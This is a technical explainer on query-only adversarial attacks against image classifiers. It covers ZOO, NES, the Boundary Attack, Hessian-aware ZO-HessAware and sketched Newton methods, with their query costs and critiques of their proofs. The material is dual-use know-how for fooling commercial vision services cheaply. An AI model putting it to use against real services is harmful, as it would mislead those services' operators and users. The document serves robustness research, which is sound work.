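# Hessian-aware and low-frequency zeroth-order attacks on image classifiers

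## Searching for adversarial images with queries alone

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to see, so that an image classifier gives the wrong answer. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard example of a network that correctly names a photograph of a panda but gives a different answer for a copy that looks identical. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that a picture made to fool one network often fools another with a different design or different training data.

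The standard way to find such an alteration uses the gradient of a loss, which gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Someone with a copy of the network can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass, but someone attacking a commercial service over the internet can only send an image and read the answer, which together make one query. Services charge for queries and limit how fast customers can send them, so the attacker wants to use as few as possible.

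### Goals, limits and access

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier assigns the altered image to any wrong class. A targeted attack must make the classifier choose a specific wrong class that the attacker picked beforehand. This is harder, especially on ImageNet, a photograph dataset where classifiers choose among 1,000 classes.

The alteration also has to stay small, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the usual ways to measure it. The original image $x_0$ and the altered image $x$ are each a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x_{0,i})^2}$, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number, $\max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}|$. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 lets every value move by up to 5% of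 its range. If every value in a 224 × 224 colour image moves that far, the L2 distance is about 19, so results under one kind of limit do not carry over to the other. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

Attackers also differ in what they can see, and Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) sorted attacks on this basis in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Gradient-based attacks need the network itself. Score-based attacks need its class probabilities or its logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Label-only attacks, which Brendel and colleagues call decision-based and others call hard-label, need only the predicted class. A transfer-based attacker trains a surrogate model, uses its gradients to make an image that fools it, and hopes the same image fools the target.

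Real services fall at different points on this scale. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) cite Google Photos, which attached labels without scores, and Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for a varying number of top classes. They also measured how many more queries an attack needs when it gets less information, using targeted attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with all class probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top class.

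### The attack loss

A score-based attacker needs a number that falls steadily as the image gets closer to fooling the classifier. The usual choice is a margin loss. Let $F(x)_k$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and let $t_0$ be the correct class. For an untargeted attack, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, minimize

$$f(x) = \max\Big\{\log F(x)_{t_0} - \max_{i \neq t_0} \log F(x)_i,\; -\kappa\Big\}.$$

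The first term is the log score of the correct class minus the highest log score among the other classes. The attack succeeds once this difference drops below zero. The constant $\kappa \ge 0$ sets how far below zero the attacker keeps pushing it, and Chen and colleagues normally leave $\kappa$ at zero. For a targeted attack on class $t$, the first term becomes $\max_{i \neq t} \log F(x)_i - \log F(x)_t$.

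The logarithms matter because trained networks tend to be very confident. In one of Chen and colleagues' test cases, Inception v3 gave "bagel" a probability of 97% and the target class, "grand piano", 0.0006%. If a trial change multiplies the piano's probability by ten, the difference between the two probabilities hardly moves, but the difference between their logarithms shrinks by 2.3. Carlini and Wagner had used differences between logits for the same purpose. For a standard classifier, these exactly equal the differences between log-probabilities, because $F(x)_k = e^{Z(x)_k} / \sum_i e^{Z(x)_i}$, where $Z$ denotes the logits, and the denominator cancels in the subtraction. An attacker who sees precise probabilities can therefore compute the logit margin.

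To keep the change small, the attacker can add a penalty and minimize $\|x - x_0\|_2^2 + c\,f(x)$ for some constant $c$. They can instead set a hard limit on the distance, lower $f$ step by step, and after each step move the image back to the nearest point within the limit. A label-only attacker cannot compute $f$. From each query, they learn only which side of the decision boundary the image is on. This boundary is the surface in image space that separates one predicted class from another.

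### What one gradient costs

Methods that minimize a function from its values alone, with no gradients supplied, go by the name of zeroth-order methods. The most direct one rebuilds the gradient a coordinate at a time. To learn how $f$ responds to pixel value $i$, the attacker nudges that value up and down by a small amount $h$ and takes the two-sided finite difference

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

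where $e_i$ is the direction that changes value $i$ and nothing else. The error shrinks in proportion to $h^2$, so accuracy is rarely the obstacle. The bill is. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and two queries for each makes 301,056 queries for one gradient. Small images are far cheaper: 1,568 queries for a handwritten digit from MNIST (28 × 28, greyscale) and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32, colour).

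Ilyas and colleagues report that one image-recognition service charges $2.40 per thousand queries. At that rate, estimating one gradient for an ImageNet-sized image costs about $720, and Chen and colleagues note that a targeted attack can need hundreds of gradient steps. One-sided differences, which compare $f(x + h e_i)$ with a single shared value $f(x)$, only halve the cost.

### Random directions, and why dimension hurts

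Instead of visiting every coordinate, an attacker can try $q$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_q$ that change all the pixels at once, and average what they reveal:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{f(x + \mu u_j) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_j .$$

This takes $q + 1$ queries, where the attacker chooses $q$ to fit the query budget. When the step $\mu$ is small, each fraction is close to $u_j \cdot g$, the slope of $f$ along $u_j$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Each direction then contributes $(u_j \cdot g)\,u_j$. If the entries of $u_j$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of this contribution is exactly $g$.

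A single contribution is a very poor estimate, though. The vector $u_j$ has one component along $g$ and $d - 1$ components that have nothing to do with $g$, and the formula multiplies all of them by the same slope. An identity in Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, makes the damage exact. For Gaussian $u$,

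$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g \cdot u)^2\, u u^\top\big] = \|g\|^2 I + 2\, g g^\top .$$

Summing the diagonal gives an expected squared length of $(d+2)\|g\|^2$ for one contribution. Subtracting the squared length of its mean, $\|g\|^2$, leaves an expected squared error of $(d+1)\|g\|^2$, and averaging over $q$ independent directions divides this by $q$. On a 224 × 224 image, the attacker would need about 150,000 directions to make the error as small as the gradient. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, stress that a smaller $\mu$ does not reduce this part of the error, which comes from the randomness of the directions.

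Some of that error is in the estimate's length, which an attacker can correct by rescaling the step. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, measure the error that remains after the best possible rescaling. By their formula, $q$ directions drawn uniformly at random recover a share $q/(d + q - 1)$ of the gradient's squared length. Fifty directions on a 224 × 224 image recover 0.03%. Even $d$ directions recover only about half, whereas one-sided coordinate differences recover essentially all of it with the same number of queries. Berahas and colleagues conclude from their own analysis that random directions have no advantage over finite differences for standard optimization methods that need accurate gradients.

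Attackers use inaccurate gradient estimates because an attack can succeed with them. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave an attacker the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's entries and random signs for the rest. One step with an L-infinity size of 0.05 fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of images.

A rough gradient forces the attacker to take shorter steps, and on some functions the extra steps use up all the queries saved. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, work out when this happens. If gradient descent with true gradients needs on the order of $T$ steps to reach a point where the slope is nearly flat, random search needs on the order of $dT$ function values in general, and no method can improve on that order when $d$ is large compared with $T$. Fewer are needed if the function has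 little total curvature, as measured by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the pixel values. If one fixed matrix bounds the Hessian from above wherever $f$ is below its starting value, and the diagonal of that matrix adds up to at most $E$ times the largest curvature allowed, then on the order of $ET$ function values are enough. Random search with plain Gaussian directions achieves this if it keeps only the steps that lower $f$.

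These theorems show that a Gaussian search already benefits from low total curvature without estimating which directions are curved, so a method that uses queries to estimate curvature has to outperform it. The theorems do not predict how many queries an attack will take, because attack losses have kinks and the attacker stops at the first misclassification.

### Three early attacks

ZOO, the attack of Chen and colleagues, goes coordinate by coordinate. In each round the attacker picks 128 pixel values, estimates the slope for each from two queries, and updates those values only. Adding the value at the current image gives a second difference,

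$$\hat h_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - 2 f(x) + f(x - h e_i)}{h^2},$$

which estimates the curvature along that coordinate at almost no extra cost. The attacker can then take a Newton step, dividing the slope by the curvature so that steeply curved coordinates move less. This early use of curvature did not pay off. Untargeted attacks succeeded every time with or without it, but the Newton version took 2.75 minutes per MNIST image against 1.38 for ADAM, a standard optimizer that adapts its steps to past slopes, and 4.41 against 3.43 on CIFAR-10. Each $\hat h_i$ is one entry on the diagonal of the Hessian, so the method ignores any curvature that arises from pixels changing together.

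For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues also reduced the number of variables by searching over a 32 × 32 colour pattern (3,072 numbers) and enlarging it to the size of the image. They fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of images within 1,500 rounds, or up to 384,000 queries. They mentioned the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a weighted sum of cosine waves, as another way to reduce the number of variables.

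The second attack, from Ilyas and colleagues, uses natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws Gaussian directions, queries the image shifted both ways along each one, averages the results into a gradient estimate, and moves each pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of its estimated gradient. They report using 50 trial points per estimate, so the median of 11,550 queries corresponds to 231 estimates. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, these 25 pairs of shifts recover roughly one ten-thousandth of the squared gradient on an image of Inception's size. The attack still reached its target class on 99.2% of images.

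The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs only labels, and it works backwards. For an untargeted attack it starts from random noise that the classifier already puts in a wrong class, then walks towards the original image while staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary:

1. Draw a Gaussian direction and scale it to a set fraction of the current distance from the original.
2. Project the result so that the distance to the original stays the same, then move slightly closer to the original.
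3. Query the new image. Keep it if the class is still wrong, and otherwise go back.

The attacker tunes the sideways step so that about half of the sideways moves stay adversarial, a sign that the boundary looks nearly flat at that scale. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, the walk ended with smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack found, but it took about 1.2 million queries on average to converge. The images became hard to tell from the originals much sooner. (These query counts come from attacks with different goals and stopping rules, so they do not rank the three methods.)

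### Where should trial directions come from?

Brendel and colleagues write that the efficiency of their walk "crucially depends on the proposal distribution", the rule by which it picks random moves. The efficiency of score-based attacks likewise depends on the probability distribution from which the attacker draws trial directions, usually called the search distribution. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues argue that NES is already close to the best possible estimator if the gradient could be any vector. If so, reducing the number of queries further requires knowing something about the gradient in advance.

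Cheng and colleagues show how such knowledge enters. Let the trial directions have length 1 and covariance matrix $C = \mathbb{E}[u u^\top]$, which records how much of the search goes into each direction, and let $\bar g$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. As $\mu$ shrinks, the share of the squared gradient that $q$ trials recover is

$$\frac{(\bar g^\top C \bar g)^2}{\left(1 - \frac{1}{q}\right)\bar g^\top C^2 \bar g + \frac{1}{q}\,\bar g^\top C \bar g}.$$

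For a single trial, this reduces to $\bar g^\top C \bar g$, the average squared cosine of the angle between the trial direction and the gradient. A search that samples all directions evenly gives $1/d$. A search that always tried the gradient direction would give 1, but the attacker would already have to know the gradient. Cheng and colleagues bias $C$ towards the gradient of a surrogate model, which works only if the attacker has such a model.

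The formula describes how well an attacker learns the slope at one point, but not how far the attacker can then move before the slope changes, which depends on the Hessian. An attacker with a limited number of queries has to consider both when choosing the distribution from which to draw trial directions. Hessian-aware attackers estimate the curvature of the loss and adjust the distribution to take longer trial steps in directions where the loss curves gently and shorter ones where it curves steeply. Low-frequency attackers draw only smooth patterns built from slowly varying cosine waves. They assume that these patterns capture enough of the useful gradient to make up for the directions they exclude.

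## How Hessian-aware attacks use curvature

### Preconditioning

Zhu (2020), in *Hessian Inverse Approximation as Covariance for Random Perturbation in Black-Box Problems*, explains the value of curvature with a function of two variables:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{100x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2}.$$

The gradient is $(100x_1, x_2)$, and the Hessian $H$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The function therefore looks like a valley with steep walls along $x_1$ and a nearly flat floor along $x_2$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies $x_1$ by $1 - 100\eta$ and $x_2$ by $1 - \eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.02, $x_1$ grows in magnitude. At $\eta = 0.01$, $x_1$ reaches zero in one step, but $x_2$ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

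Preconditioning rescales the variables so that one step size works for both. With $z_1 = 10x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$, the function $(100x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ becomes $(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2$, a round bowl, and gradient descent with step size 1 reaches the bottom in one step. In the original variables, this is the Newton step $x - H^{-1}g$. For valleys at an angle to the axes, the change of variables is $z = H^{1/2}x$, where $H^{1/2}$ is the matrix whose square is $H$.

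An attacker who searches with random directions can apply the rescaling when sampling them. For this valley, Zhu suggests directions with covariance $\mathrm{diag}(0.01, 1)$, which on average change $x_1$ by a tenth as much as $x_2$. The curvature terms then match, since $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1 \times 1^2$.

### The ZO-HessAware update

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, turned this idea into an attack called ZO-HessAware. It works as follows:

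1. Every $p$ steps, estimate the Hessian at the current image. Call the estimate $\tilde H$.
2. Draw $b$ standard Gaussian vectors $u_i$ and set $\tilde u_i = \tilde H^{-1/2}u_i$, which gives directions from the distribution $N(0, \tilde H^{-1})$.
3. Query the image shifted by $\mu$ along each direction and compute
$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{f(x + \mu \tilde u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\,\tilde u_i .$$
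4. Move to $x - \eta \tilde g$, then bring the image back within the distance limit.

The formula in step 3 is the ordinary random-direction estimate, and only the draw has changed. For small $\mu$, its average is now

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde u\, \tilde u^\top\big]\, g = \tilde H^{-1} g .$$

Sampling Hessian-aware directions instead of plain Gaussian ones gives an estimate of the Newton direction rather than the gradient $g$, so the attacker doesn't have to divide by the curvature in a separate step.

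The attacker still takes far shorter steps than Newton's method. In the rescaled variables, the attack is an ordinary Gaussian search on a function whose curvature is more even across directions, but its noise still grows with the number of pixels. Ye and colleagues' theory therefore sets the step size to $\eta = b/(4(d+2))$, where $b$ is the number of search directions and $d$ is the number of pixel values. With 50 directions on a 224 × 224 colour image, the step is about 1/12,000 of a Newton step.

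Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *PaZO*, asked whether another power of the Hessian would serve better. They studied directions of the form $H^{-\alpha}u$ on least-squares problems with noisy data, where the leading error after $T$ steps is proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H^{2\alpha - 1})\,\mathrm{tr}(H^{1 - 2\alpha})}{T},$$

and $\mathrm{tr}$ means the sum of the diagonal entries. The product of the two traces is never below $d^2$, and $\alpha = 1/2$, which gives covariance $H^{-1}$, attains that minimum. For the two-variable valley, plain directions ($\alpha = 0$) give 1.01 × 101, or about 102, against a minimum of 4. The result supports the choice of $H^{-1}$, although it concerns fitting a model to random samples of data, and an attack on a single image has no such samples.

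Ye and colleagues also compare ZO-HessAware with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an older optimizer that draws its trial points from a learned covariance much like $\tilde H^{-1}$. CMA-ES picks the trials with the lowest function values as its search directions, whereas ZO-HessAware weights every direction by the measured change in the loss. It can therefore also use a trial that raises the loss, by moving the image in the opposite direction.

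### What the convergence theorem assumes

The main theorem covers functions whose curvature lies between $\tau > 0$ and $L$ in every direction. The lower limit makes the function strongly convex, so it has a single minimum $x^*$. The Hessian must also change by at most $\gamma$ per unit of distance.

The estimate $\tilde H$ has to satisfy

$$\rho \tilde H \preceq H \preceq (2 - \rho)\tilde H, \qquad 0 < \rho \le 1,$$

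which means that the true curvature along any direction lies between $\rho$ and $2 - \rho$ times the estimated curvature. A perfect estimate has $\rho = 1$. Finally, the search must start close to $x^*$, within a distance proportional to $\rho/\gamma$. Under these conditions, one step gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_{t+1}) - f(x^*)] \le \left(1 - \frac{b\rho}{16(d+2)}\right)\big(f(x_t) - f(x^*)\big) + \Delta_\mu ,$$

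where $\Delta_\mu$ is an error that vanishes as $\mu$ shrinks. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore takes on the order of $\frac{d}{b\rho}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ steps.

An attack meets few of these conditions. Its loss is not convex, and it starts from a correctly classified image, which may not be near a minimum. Ye and colleagues prove a second theorem for starting points far from a minimum, but its guarantee is weaker than the standard one for plain random search by a factor of $L/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the smallest curvature in $\tilde H$. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect Hessian-aware search to be faster far from a minimum, though it doesn't prove that it is slower, because both guarantees are upper bounds.

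Zhu adds that the proofs ignore the randomness in the Hessian estimate. This matters less if the attacker estimates $\tilde H$ from separate queries before drawing the directions, because the theorem then applies with $\tilde H$ fixed. Estimates from a few random samples are more of a problem because they have no guaranteed $\rho$.

### From the largest eigenvalue to the (k+1)-th

The eigenvalues of the Hessian, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, are the curvatures along its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to each other. Ye and colleagues compare their method with a bound of order $\frac{dL}{\tau}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ queries for plain random search. The ratio $L/\tau$ appears because, as in the valley, the steepest direction limits the step size, and progress is then slowest along the flattest direction.

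Suppose the attacker learns the $k$ steepest eigenvectors, collects them as the columns of $V$, and puts their eigenvalues in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. The estimate is then

$$\tilde H = V \Lambda V^\top + 5\lambda_{k+1} I .$$

Rescaling by $\tilde H$ flattens the $k$ steepest directions. It treats all the others alike, so the steepest of those, with curvature $\lambda_{k+1}$, now limits the step, and the bound becomes $\frac{d\lambda_{k+1}}{\tau}$, up to logarithmic factors. In the two-variable valley with $k = 1$, $\tilde H$ has entries 105 and 5. The rescaled curvatures are 100/105 and 1/5, and the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 5. (The factor of 5 in the formula leaves room for errors in the estimated eigenvectors.)

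The proof of the query bound needs a correction. It uses a batch of $b$ directions, with $b$ of order $dk$. When $b = dk$ and $k = 10$, the prescribed step is 2.5 times a Newton step, which overshoots enough to increase the error. The mistake comes from a lemma that omits the cross terms between different directions and fails once $b$ exceeds about $d + 3$. An attacker can still achieve the same order of queries with about $d$ directions per step by re-estimating the Hessian only every $k$ steps, provided the old estimate stays accurate in between.

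A larger problem is the comparison with plain search, for which $dL/\tau$ can be far too pessimistic. On a quadratic function, a step of $-\eta(u \cdot g)u$ along one Gaussian direction gives an average loss of

$$f(x) - \eta\|g\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(\mathrm{tr}(H)\|g\|^2 + 2 g^\top H g\Big).$$

With a well-chosen $\eta$, plain search therefore needs on the order of $\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H) + 2L}{\tau}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ queries. Peng and colleagues proved the same benefit from low total curvature for more general functions.

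For a 224 × 224 colour image where ten Hessian eigenvalues equal 1,000 and the other 150,518 equal 1, perfect preconditioning reduces $\mathrm{tr}(H) + 2L$ from 162,518 to 150,530, a saving of only about 7%. The published bounds imply a thousandfold saving. The ten eigenvalues would have to reach about 12,500 before preconditioning halved the number of queries. The saving depends on how much of the total curvature lies in the few steepest directions.

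Ye and colleagues treat it as an empirical fact that a few directions dominate the Hessian, but the works they cite deal with regression and with the structure and training of deep networks. *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also reports a low-rank Hessian, but with respect to the parameters of a model adapting to new data. None of this work establishes how curvature is spread across the pixels of one image.

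### Learning the steep directions with the power method

Ye and colleagues obtain $\tilde H$ in three ways, the first of which is the power method. The attacker starts with $k$ perpendicular directions, multiplies each by the Hessian, makes the results perpendicular again, and repeats. Each multiplication scales a direction's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the components along the eigenvectors with the steepest curvature soon dominate. In the valley, one pass makes the steep component 100 times larger relative to the flat one.

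The attacker never needs the whole Hessian, because differences between function values give its product with a direction $v$, one entry at a time:

$$[Hv]_i \approx \frac{f(x + \mu v + \mu e_i) - f(x + \mu v - \mu e_i) + f(x - \mu e_i) - f(x + \mu e_i)}{2\mu^2} .$$

The first two terms measure the slope along pixel value $i$ after a move along $v$, and the last two measure it before the move. Each of the $k$ directions takes $2d$ queries, and all of them share the slopes at $x$, which take another $2d$. One pass therefore takes $2dk + 2d$ queries.

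With $k = 10$ on a 224 × 224 colour image, one pass takes 3.3 million queries, which would cost almost $8,000 at the price Ilyas and colleagues reported. The same number of queries would be enough for about 287 targeted attacks at the median query count of their NES attack. On MNIST, a pass takes 17,248 queries. The theorem on query savings covers only this version. Ye and colleagues call it very expensive and ran their attacks with the two approximations below, which need fewer queries.

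### Sampling curvature in random directions

The second approximation takes second differences along $b$ Gaussian directions:

$$\tilde H = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{\big|f(x + \mu u_i) + f(x - \mu u_i) - 2f(x)\big|}{2\mu^2}\, u_i u_i^\top + \lambda I .$$

This needs about $2b$ queries, and $b$ can be far smaller than $d$. The positive constant $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible. The attacker can compute $\tilde H^{-1/2}$ from the $b$ directions without storing the full matrix, which would have 22.7 billion entries for an ImageNet image.

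The absolute values are needed because a non-convex loss can curve downwards. A negative second difference could give $\tilde H$ a negative eigenvalue, and then $\tilde H^{-1}$ could not be a covariance matrix. With the absolute value, the search treats downward curvature like upward curvature of the same size. It can still miss strong curvature. For example, the second difference of $f = (100x_1^2 - 100x_2^2)/2$ along the diagonal is zero.

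Even with unlimited samples, this formula does not recover the Hessian. On a convex quadratic, its average is

$$H + \left(\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{2} + \lambda\right) I .$$

Ye and colleagues derive an extra multiple of the identity matrix in one of their lemmas, but still conclude that a small $\mu$ and a large $b$ make the approximation very good, even though the extra term does not shrink with $\mu$. For a convex quadratic, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue cannot exceed its trace, so the steepest direction in the averaged estimate is at most three times as curved as the flattest. For the valley, ignoring $\lambda$, the estimated entries are 150.5 and 51.5, while the true ones are 100 and 1. Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, also find this central-difference form biased. Replacing $u_i u_i^\top$ with $u_i u_i^\top - I$ removes the extra term,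 but the absolute values must also be removed.

With few samples, the estimate barely affects the search along the steep directions. Outside the space spanned by the $b$ sampled directions, $\tilde H$ is $\lambda I$. On average, only a fraction $b/d$ of the squared length of any fixed direction, including the steepest, lies inside that space. The estimate can therefore reduce the search variance along the steepest direction by at most a fraction $b/d$ on average, relative to a search with covariance $I/\lambda$. With $b = 50$, that is 6.4% on MNIST and 0.03% on a 224 × 224 colour image. If this version saves many queries on ImageNet, it is probably not because it has found the steep directions.

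### Squared gradients as a substitute for curvature

The third approximation costs no extra queries. After each step, the attacker squares every entry of the estimate $\tilde g$ and updates a running average:

$$D_t = \nu D_{t-1} + (1 - \nu)\,\tilde g^2, \qquad \tilde H_t = \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{D_t}{1 - \nu^t}\right).$$

The constant $\nu$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old steps lose weight in the average. The ADAM optimizer keeps the same kind of average but divides each step by the average's square root. ZO-HessAware uses the average itself as the Hessian and applies it when drawing the next directions.

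Squared gradients differ from second derivatives. Doubling the loss doubles every second derivative but quadruples every squared gradient. At the point (0.01, 1) in the valley, both slopes equal 1, so their squares are equal even though the curvatures differ by a factor of 100. At (1, 1), the squares differ by a factor of 10,000.

Ye and colleagues reply that such diagonal approximations work well in training neural networks, but they concede that theirs is heuristic and has no convergence rate. In training, gradients can be related to the Hessian. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, assume that the average outer product of the individual data points' gradients equals the Hessian at the minimum, which holds for suitably scaled least squares. But an attack on one image has only one gradient, and at a smooth minimum that gradient is zero whatever the curvature.

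Random directions add a second difficulty. If the search starts with plain Gaussian directions, the average squared entry for pixel value $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g_i^2] = \frac{\|g\|^2}{b} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{b}\right)g_i^2 .$$

The first term is noise from all the other pixels and is the same for every $i$. With 50 directions on an ImageNet-sized image, this noise is about 3,000 times as large as the second term for a typical pixel, and a longer running average does not remove it. The diagonal is therefore nearly uniform unless a few pixels account for a large share of the gradient.

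A uniform diagonal still changes the step size. If all its entries settle at a common value $h$, the formulas give $h^3 = \|g\|^2/b$, and the average step has a length proportional to $\|g\|^{1/3}$, so a gradient ten times smaller shortens the step by a factor of only about 2. This may well help an attacker on flat parts of the loss, but it requires no knowledge of curvature.

Other methods use squared gradient estimates but don't interpret them as a Hessian. *ZO-AdaMM* (2019) adapts an Adam-type optimizer to black-box attacks, and *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the running averages more accurate. Zhao and colleagues estimate the diagonal of the Hessian from second differences, which takes one more query per step, but they also mix in squared gradients. The abstract of *Hessian-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ye, Huang and colleagues,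 2025), the journal version of ZO-HessAware, mentions the power-method and Gaussian approximations but not the diagonal one.

### Curvature in a piecewise-linear network

Ye and colleagues attack the margin between logits, and their MNIST classifier uses ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. The network's logits are therefore piecewise linear in the pixels, meaning that the input space divides into regions where the logits are linear functions of the image. The margin loss is piecewise linear too. Its Hessian is zero inside each region and undefined on the borders, so the loss is not strongly convex anywhere.

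A penalty on the L2 distance does not help. The Hessian of $\|x - x_0\|_2^2$ is $2I$, the same in every direction, so preconditioning has nothing to correct. This may be partly why the Newton version of ZOO was slower than the ADAM version.

There is a reasonable reply, which is that second differences compare points some distance apart and can pick up the bends between regions. What they measure is closer to the curvature of a smoothed loss,

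$$f_\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_u[f(x + \mu u)],$$

which averages the loss over Gaussian shifts. Qiu and colleagues show that the corrected estimators, which subtract the identity matrix, have exactly the Hessian of $f_\mu$ as their average. An attacker moves by finite steps and so has good reason to care how the slope changes over a finite distance.

The measured curvature then depends on the attacker's choice of $\mu$. For example, $|x|$ has no curvature except at its kink. After smoothing, its second derivative is about $0.8/\mu$ at the kink, or 80 for $\mu = 0.01$ and 800 for $\mu = 0.001$, and almost zero five smoothing widths away. Ye and colleagues bound the gap between the smoothed and true Hessians by $\gamma\mu\sqrt{d+1}$, but the bound requires a Hessian that changes gradually, which a piecewise-linear loss lacks. The smoothed curvature can still guide a search if $\mu$ suits the length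 of the attacker's steps, but the theorem does not provide a way to choose $\mu$.

### Noise in second differences

Services may round their scores or add random noise to them, and second differences amplify such errors far more than slope estimates do. Suppose each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and $\mu = 0.01$. The second difference $f(x + \mu u) + f(x - \mu u) - 2f(x)$ then has an error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6} \times 0.0001$, which becomes about 2.4 after dividing by $\mu^2$. For a two-sided slope estimate, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.0001/(2\mu)$, or about 0.007.

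This noise makes the power method unreliable. Each entry of a Hessian-vector product has an error of about 1, and over 150,528 entries the errors form a vector of length 388. Multiplying the Hessian by a unit eigenvector gives a vector whose length is the size of the eigenvalue, so one multiplication cannot reliably identify a direction whose curvature is below several hundred. In the Gaussian version, the absolute values stop positive and negative errors from cancelling. A flat loss would appear to have an average second difference of about 2 in every direction, and this bias adds another multiple of the identity matrix to $\tilde H$.

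Increasing $\mu$ to 0.1 reduces the error of the second difference to 0.024. But on an ImageNet-sized image, a typical Gaussian shift would then have an L2 length of 39, twice that of the largest change an L-infinity limit of 0.05 allows. The attacker would therefore be measuring curvature well outside the region they are searching.

The other remedy, averaging, is slow. In Qiu and colleagues' bound for a Hessian estimate from $K$ directions, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds about $d^2\sigma^2/(K\mu^4)$ to the squared error, summed over all entries. They reuse queries from earlier steps to reduce the number of new ones. Zhu uses four queries per step, two for the gradient and two for the Hessian, and keeps a running average of the Hessian estimates. That average converges to the Hessian at the minimum, but the proof assumes a smooth loss, and the method uses a full $d \times d$ matrix.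 Zhu tested it on MNIST, where $d$ is 784.

This objection is much weaker for a classifier that returns precise, repeatable scores, because the noise is close to zero. It does not apply to the diagonal version, which takes no second differences.

### Newton steps in a small subspace

The attacker can also measure curvature only in the directions they are about to use. Berglund, Khirirat and Wang (2022), in *Zeroth-Order Randomized Subspace Newton Methods*, call this sketching. In each step the attacker picks $m$ perpendicular directions $s_1, \dots, s_m$, which form the columns of a matrix $S$, and estimates the slope along each one. They also estimate the curvature for each pair:

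$$[\tilde H_S]_{ij} = \frac{f(x + \alpha s_i + \alpha s_j) - f(x + \alpha s_i) - f(x + \alpha s_j) + f(x)}{\alpha^2} .$$

The attacker then solves the small system $\tilde H_S w = -\tilde g_S$, where $\tilde g_S$ contains the $m$ slopes, and moves by $\gamma S w$. Here $\gamma$ is a step size. Berglund and colleagues count $m(m+1)/2$ queries per step. This count leaves out the $m$ single shifts and the query at $x$, so a step with $m = 3$ takes 10 queries instead of 6, unless the attacker already has some of the values.

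They prove that this method can need fewer queries than the power-method version of ZO-HessAware on strongly convex functions. The comparison leaves out the queries that the power method itself needs, and it assumes that the directions in $S$ are eigenvectors of the Hessian, which an attacker does not know. In the two-variable valley, the axes are eigenvectors, so exact Newton steps along $x_1$ and then $x_2$ reach the minimum in one round. If the valley lies at 45 degrees to the axes, each round reduces the distance to the minimum by only about 4%, and a hundredfold reduction takes about 115 rounds.

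For their attack, Berglund and colleagues let each direction change a single pixel. They limited the curvatures to a fixed positive range and added directions, up to 20, whenever a step failed to lower the loss. In untargeted attacks on an MNIST network with a budget of 50,000 queries, they compared this method with the Gaussian version of ZO-HessAware, which also checked whether each step lowered the loss:

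| | Sketched Newton | Gaussian ZO-HessAware |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 95.33% |
| Median queries | 2,336 | 815 |
| Mean queries | 2,510 | 4,164 |

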